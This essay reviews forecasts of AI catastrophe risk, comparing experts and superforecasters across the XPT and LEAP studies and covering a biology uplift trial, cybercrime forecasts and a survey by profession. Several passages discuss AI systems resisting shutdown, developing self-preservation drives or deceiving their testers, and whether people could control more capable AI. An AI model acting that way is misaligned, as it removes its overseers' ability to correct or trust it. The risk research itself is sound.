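Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. The format may be partly to blame. In the discussion beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the details by the time it came. Others found written comments a poor way to find the source of a disagreement. Still, the institute later brought together 22 people for a more intensive debate, and its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one side at 20% and the other at 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100.

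Superforecasters thought AI risk deserved attention despite their low estimates. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.38% can reasonably conclude that far too few people are working to prevent it.

### Who counted as an expert

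The XPT's AI experts were probably more worried than AI researchers in general. Commenters on the institute's announcement, quoting the tournament report, point out that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Experts also had less reason to take part. Superforecasters regularly enter forecasting tournaments, but a busy scientist would need an unusual interest in existential risk to spend months on one. The commenters cite dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

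This bias is useful for comparing security-focused and catastrophe-focused researchers, because experts with strong ties to effective altruism are closer to the catastrophe-focused group than a random sample of AI researchers would be. But the 3% estimate doesn't represent what AI experts in general believe about extinction.

LEAP's panel is broader. It launched with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people working on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panellists give probabilities and reasons for events whose outcomes can be checked later, and the institute plans to continue the panel until 2028. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of the claims of AI company heads about imminent superintelligence. These experts therefore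 don't represent the catastrophe-focused group well, but they are a better guide to expert opinion as a whole.

The ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included the XPT's threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panellists considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for an AI-related catastrophe. They are shown here beside the medians of the XPT's AI experts, who assumed no particular speed of progress.

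| Deadline | LEAP experts, slow progress (2026) | LEAP experts, rapid progress (2026) | XPT AI experts, no condition (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 12% |

If a person thinks moderate progress carries a moderate risk, their overall estimate should fall between their estimates for slow and rapid progress. The LEAP experts' overall median for 2100 is therefore probably below 10%. The XPT's AI experts gave 12% in 2022, before most of the AI progress that might have alarmed them. The LEAP experts' estimate for slow progress, 2%, is about the same as the XPT superforecasters' overall estimate of 2.13%.

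We can't attribute all of this to recruitment, since the two studies also used different methods and took place almost four years apart. But it suggests that some of the XPT's gap between experts and superforecasters depended on which experts took part. A security researcher who reads that experts put the chance of AI catastrophe at 12% therefore has good reason to ask how those experts were recruited.

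LEAP's experts still gave a median 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, the share was about 30%. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in every other route to disaster, so that a pandemic or a war without AI would be hard to imagine. This makes "caused by AI" harder to define, and people who agree about the chance of a terrible war might still disagree about whether AI caused it.

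### When superforecasters expect more harm

Respondents in the same wave also estimated the chance of a much smaller AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put this at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035.

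The gap between 70% and 62% is small. The two figures correspond to annual risks of about 5% and 4% if the risk is spread evenly over the period. The original panel had only 60 superforecasters, and a different group might have given 62% or less. The result is better evidence that superforecasters and experts are about equally worried about disasters on this scale than that superforecasters are more worried.

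Even so, this is a marked change from the XPT, and expectations about AI progress don't seem to account for it. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that the two groups usually forecast similar progress and that, where they differed, experts tended to expect more. A more likely explanation is that an accident with 50 deaths doesn't require superhuman AI. Panellists most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Someone who starts from base rates can count many past industrial accidents, software failures and cyberattacks, then estimate how often AI will be involved in such events over the next 25 years.

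The effect of event size is easiest to see with the deadline held at 2050.

| Event by 2050 | Study | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | LEAP, 2026 | 62% | 70% | 0.9 |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | XPT, 2022 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | XPT, 2022 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |

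The order of the groups appears to reverse between the smallest event and the larger ones, but the figures come from different panels in different years, and opinions have moved since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society more than experts did between 2025 and 2026, so their estimates for catastrophe may have risen too. For the death of 10% of humanity, the institute's highlights from the ninth wave give only the experts' medians. A proper test would compare both groups' answers on the small and the large event in that wave.

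The comparison between catastrophe and extinction is firmer, because the same people answered both questions in the XPT. At every deadline, the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' was larger for extinction than for catastrophe. The gap in percentage points was smaller for extinction, at less than three points by 2100 compared with about ten for catastrophe, because both groups thought extinction less likely. The ratio is more useful for understanding why the groups disagree, while the gap in points is a better measure of how much expected harm is in dispute.

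A growing multiple can come from modest differences in outlook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction requires four things to go wrong in succession. A worried forecaster gives each a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, while a sceptic gives each 40%. They differ only mildly on each step, but the first forecaster's overall probability is 0.6^4, or 13%, about five times the second's, which is 0.4^4, or 2.6%. The ratio grows with the number of steps a disaster needs, and for an event that needs only one step it would be just 1.5.

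Some of the difference may also come from how people handle very small numbers. As part of the XPT project, researchers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about one in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. An institute employee thought this effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, since experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the difference in experience might widen the gap, because a superforecaster may be comfortable writing 0.0001% where an expert who considers the event about as unlikely writes 0.1%.

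### Cybercrime

LEAP also asked about losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI, a risk that security specialists deal with every day. These losses came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion of 2022. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Panellists expected much of the increase to come from fraud, made easier by deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. Those with the highest forecasts argued that AI favours attackers because old systems and human habits are slow to change.

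The experts' forecast for cybercrime is about 50% higher if AI progresses rapidly, and their forecast for a global catastrophe is five times as high. This fits the view that cybercrime grows with or without better AI, while the risk of mass death depends mostly on how powerful AI becomes.

The cybercrime forecasts look rather conservative. If reported losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, which is more than the median expert expected even with rapid progress. The experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid-progress scenario. But three years is a short period for projecting a trend, and the figures depend on how many victims complain to the FBI, so the experts may have been right to expect slower growth. People who investigate fraud or respond to intrusions for a living would be better placed to judge. LEAP has devoted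 a wave to security and geopolitics, but it doesn't have a separate category for these people.

### What superforecasters can and cannot stand in for

A majority of the national security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. The median AI expert in the XPT gave 1.1% for a period of about 28 years and 3% for about 78. Most of the practitioners were therefore below the median AI expert, as the superforecasters were. This gives some support to the idea that the XPT's split between superforecasters and AI experts may resemble the one between security-focused and catastrophe-focused researchers.

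Superforecasters can represent a way of thinking. They start from how often similar things have happened, adjust cautiously, and want a strong reason before giving a high probability to something unprecedented. Many security researchers may respond to talk of extinction by asking for precedents and a specific mechanism, which draws on some of the same habits. The XPT shows roughly what estimates those habits produced in 2022 among people who had heard the worried experts' arguments at length.

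People who work in security learn to distrust past frequencies because adversaries adapt. A forecaster might conclude that the risk is low because no cyberattack has ever killed thousands of people. A security specialist might suspect that capable attackers have so far lacked a motive, and that an AI system with its own motive or a new kind of criminal could quickly raise the risk. Even two people who both put the chance of extinction at 0.5% would respond differently to new evidence if one relied on the lack of precedent and the other had examined the possible attacks and thought defenders could stop them.

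Superforecasters also lack the technical knowledge that several of the XPT's arguments required. Some participants suggested that attacks on vulnerabilities in AI systems might delay advanced AI, and others that AI would improve security as well as weaken it. The teams debated whether an AI could prevent its own shutdown and whether organisations would give it control of critical systems. These are partly questions about software, access and how institutions behave under attack, and computer security specialists would have had relevant knowledge. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields such as AI, to distant dates or to events unlike anything in the past. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as domain experts on the short-range XPT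 questions that have resolved so far.

The best evidence on whether superforecasters' estimates can come close to those of people who study a particular threat is from biology. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of performance, such as matching teams of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. If those risks stayed constant, they would amount to about 3% and 14% over a decade. The superforecasters' estimates were relatively close to the specialists'.

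The agreement between superforecasters and biologists about epidemics supports using superforecasters as a rough substitute for experts when a question concerns deliberate misuse and a clearly defined event of moderate size. An epidemic of this kind would kill at least 2,000 times as many people as the smallest event LEAP's panellists considered, but it could still fall thousands of times short of the XPT's catastrophe. The agreement doesn't show that superforecasters and biologists would agree about extinction, and it is even weaker evidence that superforecasters would agree with people who study prompt injection or the theft of model weights.

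## Whose forecasts about AI have been more accurate?

Neither experts nor superforecasters have a clearly better record on the short-range AI forecasts that can now be checked. Experts were closer on how fast AI would improve, while superforecasters were closer on how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. Nobody has scored the forecasts of security-focused researchers as a group, but one survey scored forecasts by people whose views resemble those of the catastrophe-focused group.

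### How scoring works

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compares language models with people using the Brier score, a common measure for yes-or-no questions. The score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance scores (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question earns a score of 0.25.

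Questions about a quantity, such as a test score, need a different scoring rule. Forecasters assign probabilities to a range of values, and they score best when the range is narrow and contains the true value. Under either rule, a single result reveals little about a forecaster's accuracy because unlikely events sometimes happen.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored participants' forecasts on them. These questions covered AI, clean energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Participants had made their forecasts shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

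Four of the AI results came as a surprise. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth came in July 2025, when AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to each result.

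| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the full set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same advance in language models improved all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The experts also forecast poorly. If we treat the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question, their Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

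Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it on AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

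Across all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve, and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Despite the overall tie between the groups, the experts did better on the four AI results above.

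Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A "no change" rule looks accurate on any question about a disaster until the disaster happens. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, which is a reason to give a group's median more weight than one prominent person's estimate, at least for short-range questions.

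### Later forecasts of what AI can do

Biologists underestimated AI in their own subject. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, specialists and superforecasters estimated epidemic risk and predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

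AI's progress in mathematics surprised a larger panel. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts gave a median 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize). Their median was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, and superforecasters gave similar answers. One superforecaster, interviewed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, said the question "didn't feel harder to forecast" than others, though he added that only the accuracy of the forecasts would show whether it was.

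The survey closed on 15 September 2025. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the equations for fluid motion can break down. Some forecasters had given low numbers because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. Others had doubted that AI could solve such problems, arguing that they needed conceptual breakthroughs beyond the reach of current systems.

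Two months after the fluid-motion proof, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasts on Metaculus had put a proof around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those dates.

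Forecasters who have watched these surprises may still underestimate AI progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel to predict the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours.

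People who worried more about AI made better forecasts of its progress, though over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 respondents to a survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Of all forecasters who have been scored, these respondents come closest to the catastrophe-focused group.

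Their median forecast was almost exact on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved), and on a test of machine-learning research. They overestimated how well AI would fix software faults (88% forecast, 80.9% achieved) and underestimated how well it would use ordinary computer programs (60% forecast, 72.6% achieved). We can't conclude that they are better forecasters than the XPT's participants, because they were forecasting about one year ahead rather than nearly three, and by 2025 everyone had seen what language models could do.

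### The laboratory trial

A model can pass a virology test without being much help in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the practical benefit, run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

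The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%).

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The trial's designers had also assumed certain success rates when they chose the number of participants.

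| Source of the figure | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The virologists' largest error had little to do with AI. They overestimated how many beginners would succeed using only the internet, perhaps because people who have practised a technique for years forget how hard it was to learn. They expected 30% to succeed, and thought language models would raise that figure by only a third. The groups of forecasters were small, however, and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the ranking could be due to chance. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled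 their data, the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of the samples.

The trial provides much better evidence about how many people would succeed than about how much AI helps. At the median forecast of 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with language models would have finished, but only four did. With nine successes in total, the trial could not measure the relative benefit precisely. The statistical range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. That range includes 2.25, the ratio implied by the forecasters' median figures.

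Other results point to a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues found that people with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and that more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, although this too fell just short of statistical significance. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, which a beginner would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

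Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while participants who had them became less convinced that the models helped.

### Cyberattacks

The AI Digest's respondents made their largest error on Cybench, a cybersecurity test made up of problems from professional hacking competitions. They expected AI to solve 62% of the tasks by the end of 2025, and it solved 82%. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents neglected the existing trend, while others thought companies would hesitate to publish scores that made their models look dangerous. The respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, which it did.

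In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people estimated the chance of such an attack on critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. Their final combined forecast was 4%, and the event didn't happen. That earns a good Brier score of 0.0016, but the question closed on the deadline, when very little time remained for an attack. The conditions were also demanding, since AI had to play a substantial part, a credible body had to attribute the attack to a state, and the disruption had to be measurable. An AI-assisted attack by criminals would not have counted, however much damage it did.

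### What models can do and what people do with them

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI models can do, as the results in mathematics, virology and hacking competitions show. In the laboratory trial, they overestimated what people would achieve with the models' help. The errors may differ because a test score depends only on the model, whereas a beginner's success in the laboratory also depends on asking the right question, recognising a wrong answer and having steady hands.

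The evidence for this is thin, because the many capability forecasts are not independent and only one trial supports the claim about overestimating people. Revenue is a counterexample, since it depends on people finding AI useful enough to pay for. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

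A general expectation of slow change could also explain the superforecasters' record. They gave lower figures than the experts for AI's test scores, progress in climate technology and beginners' success in the laboratory, which made them less accurate than the experts on test scores and more accurate on the other two. However, in LEAP's recent waves, superforecasters expected about as much progress as experts did, which counts against this explanation.

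Official risk ratings can be hard to reconcile with laboratory trials. The AI Digest's respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, but it did. A model could qualify as high risk by giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training who wanted to create such a threat. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2, released after the laboratory trial, met this standard. But the forecast question was about OpenAI's rating, which can rise without a laboratory demonstration of that ability. Some forecasters may therefore have underestimated models while others overestimated beginners.

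The gap between a model's ability and a beginner's may also close when the model does the work itself. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that participants struggled with difficult hacking challenges in tests with chatbots from August 2025, even when given eight hours. People without cybersecurity expertise can now solve all of those challenges with AI agents, which carry out the steps instead of describing them. RAND adds that such tests don't measure any help AI gives defenders. The change may come later in biology, because laboratory work still needs someone at the bench. After learning the trial's results, forecasters expected only 7% of beginners with language models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The change in cybersecurity suggests that the success rate could rise faster than they expected.

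### Why a forecast for 2100 has no score

Forecasters with good short-range records in the XPT did not tend to agree about extinction, so their records do little to settle that dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the rest.

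That finding is weakened by the fact that most of the score came from subjects other than AI. A person can be excellent at predicting the price of hydrogen and have no insight into machines that outperform people. But the AI Digest's survey, which was entirely about AI, found a similar result. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

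Parry and colleagues also asked the people who forecast the laboratory trial for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, including ten superforecasters and no virologists, the median was 0.18%. That difference is small compared with the spread of all the answers, the middle half of which ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

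Few people changed their estimates much after learning the results. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change was reasonable because the trial tested beginners, who are only one possible source of an outbreak.

Waiting will not settle the larger dispute quickly either. The XPT's AI experts gave a 99.65% chance that there would be no AI catastrophe by 2030, and its superforecasters gave 99.99%. If none occurs, someone who started out thinking each group equally likely to be right should favour the superforecasters by only about 50.1% to 49.9%. If there is still no catastrophe by 2050, the split would be only about 51% to 49%, based on the groups' forecasts for that date. A catastrophe by 2030 would favour the experts by 35 to one.

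Forecasts about AI progress can be usefully scored much sooner. One XPT question asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to identify the most accurate members of LEAP's panel and examine their views on other subjects. These results could show who best understands the pace of AI progress, but a forecast of extinction also depends on what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them.

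## Does professional background explain the difference?

Security-focused and catastrophe-focused researchers might estimate AI risk differently because of their training, working habits and choice of career. If so, their estimates would differ even if they had the same facts and answered the same question. Forecasting records don't show which group understands AI risk better.

Professional background could be linked to risk estimates for two reasons. Work might change how people think, so that an engineer who spent ten years on alignment would end up more worried than if she had spent them testing banks' networks. Or people might choose their work because of what they already believe about AI. Job titles would predict risk estimates either way, so a correlation between them wouldn't show that the work had changed anyone's mind.

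### A survey by profession

One small survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), compares professions directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. The survey had no category for security researchers. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so the results are not probabilities. The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

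| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

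Safety researchers differ widely from the other two groups, which are close to each other. But the professions barely differ on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. They differ far more on whether people could switch off an AI that misbehaved. That is partly a question about defence, so security researchers might have had something useful to say about it.

The safety researchers' nine averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of these researchers rated the statements. Even so, one unusual answer would not explain the gap. If one of the seven had rated "overstated" at 5 instead of 1, their average would have risen to 2.14, still well below the academics' 3.27. Recruitment is a bigger problem, because most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported the survey. People who share a fellowship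 often share mentors and reading lists, so their answers may reflect the views of one community more than those of the profession.

Field concludes that experts cluster into two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that we can turn it off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect it to have self-preservation drives and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field bases this on correlations between answers to these statements, counting any that were statistically significant and at least 0.25. Correlations of that size show that the beliefs tend to go together, but not that the experts form two camps. The average answer on whether the risks are overstated was 3.13, close to the middle of the scale, and many respondents may hold a mixture of both views.

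Security researchers might regard AI as a tool and still doubt that its owners can control it. Ordinary software has no goals, yet attackers take control of it every day, and a security researcher may have spent a career watching this happen.

### Does learning about alignment make people worry?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms from alignment research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Another was "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (The abstract overstates this by reporting that just 21% had heard of it. In the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

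Respondents who knew these terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Field describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The seven safety researchers were very worried and presumably knew the terms, so they alone could have produced a good part of the correlation.

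Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the alignment literature than from disagreeing with it. But worry could equally be the cause, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about alignment. A worried friend or colleague might also pass on both the worry and the vocabulary. Field also found that the safety researchers were less familiar than the other respondents with standard machine learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, which describe how large sets of variables depend on each other. A sceptic could therefore argue that people worry about AI because they don't understand machine learning, and the survey would support that argument about as well as it supports Field's.

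Field also ran an experiment, which can separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay on dangerous technologies by the software engineer Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

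We should not conclude much from this experiment. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested less than five minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for years of training. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that sceptics haven't come across the arguments. The XPT is stronger evidence against that idea, because its participants argued for four months and neither side changed its view much.

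A better test would follow people over time. Some AI safety fellowships have more good applicants than places. If one of these fellowships chose by lottery among equally qualified security engineers, researchers could ask all of them for risk estimates before the draw and again two years later. Any lasting difference between those who got places and those who didn't would show how the training affected their estimates.

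### Two habits that pull in opposite directions

Once security researchers have a threat model, they try to show that the attack it describes works. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, the pseudonymous writer lc describes the informal rule behind this, "POC or GTFO". POC stands for "proof of concept", a working demonstration, and GTFO is a vulgar way of telling someone to leave. Other researchers give someone credit for finding a flaw in a product only after that person has exploited it, at least in a toy program, however persuasive their argument is.

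The rule exists because convincing attacks are easy to invent. lc explains that beginners underestimate defenders and often find that their attacks almost work but fail on some detail an engineer had already thought about. Rowhammer, for example, is an attack that corrupts data by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of a memory chip. It caused great alarm, but lc says proposals like it usually fail in practice because of small technical details that most security people don't know. Researchers who lack this knowledge start "seeing ghosts", a chess term for imagining threats that aren't on the board.

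An imagined conversation about an early internet program shows what a demonstration adds. A critic worries that attackers could overwrite memory because the program is written in C. Without a demonstration, he and the developer agree on a defence against an attack that wouldn't have worked as he described. If the developer insists on a demonstration, the critic spends eight weeks building one and finds that his original idea was wrong and the real problem is worse. They then choose a better defence, although a more inventive attacker still gets through eventually.

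This habit tends to lower estimates of extinction risk, because nobody can demonstrate extinction. One reader replied to lc that they wouldn't want a proof of concept for a misaligned superintelligence. Researchers can demonstrate parts of the problem, such as a model that deceives its testers, but someone used to seeing working exploits may not accept that these parts add up to a 10% chance that everyone dies.

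Security researchers are also taught not to trust a system just because nobody has broken it yet. In 2006 cryptographers held a conference on codes that could resist quantum computers, although the largest number anyone had factored with the relevant quantum algorithm was 15. They had no working attack on real encryption, but they had a mathematical argument that a large enough quantum computer would break it, and they knew that replacing the world's encryption would take many years. This habit of distrust tends to raise estimates of AI risk, since nobody has tested any method of controlling an AI system far more capable than people.

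The two habits are compatible because they apply to different claims. It makes sense to demand a demonstration from someone who reports a particular flaw, and to distrust someone who promises that a system has no flaws. In the AI debate, a researcher has to decide which claim needs proof. If she picks "AI will wipe us out with an engineered virus", she may ask for evidence and settle on a risk of 0.1%. If she picks "we will be able to control whatever we build", she may remember the supposedly secure systems she has seen fail and settle on 20%. Her training doesn't determine which claim she picks, so two people with the same background could give either answer.

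### The dispute over "security mindset"

The best-known argument for applying security thinking to AI comes from a catastrophe-focused researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had contrasted ordinary engineering, which is about making things work, with a "security mindset" that looks for ways to make them fail. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky argued that AI safety needs much the same attitude, because a system smarter than its designers may find solutions they never considered.

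Yudkowsky's fuller account is MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. It begins with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, a random input has a one in 10^2300 chance of doing so. At a billion random inputs a second, the program would run until the end of the universe without a fault, but an attacker who understands it might find a bad input in an afternoon. Yudkowsky thinks the most important factor is that something is searching for unusual outcomes, whether or not we would call it an enemy.

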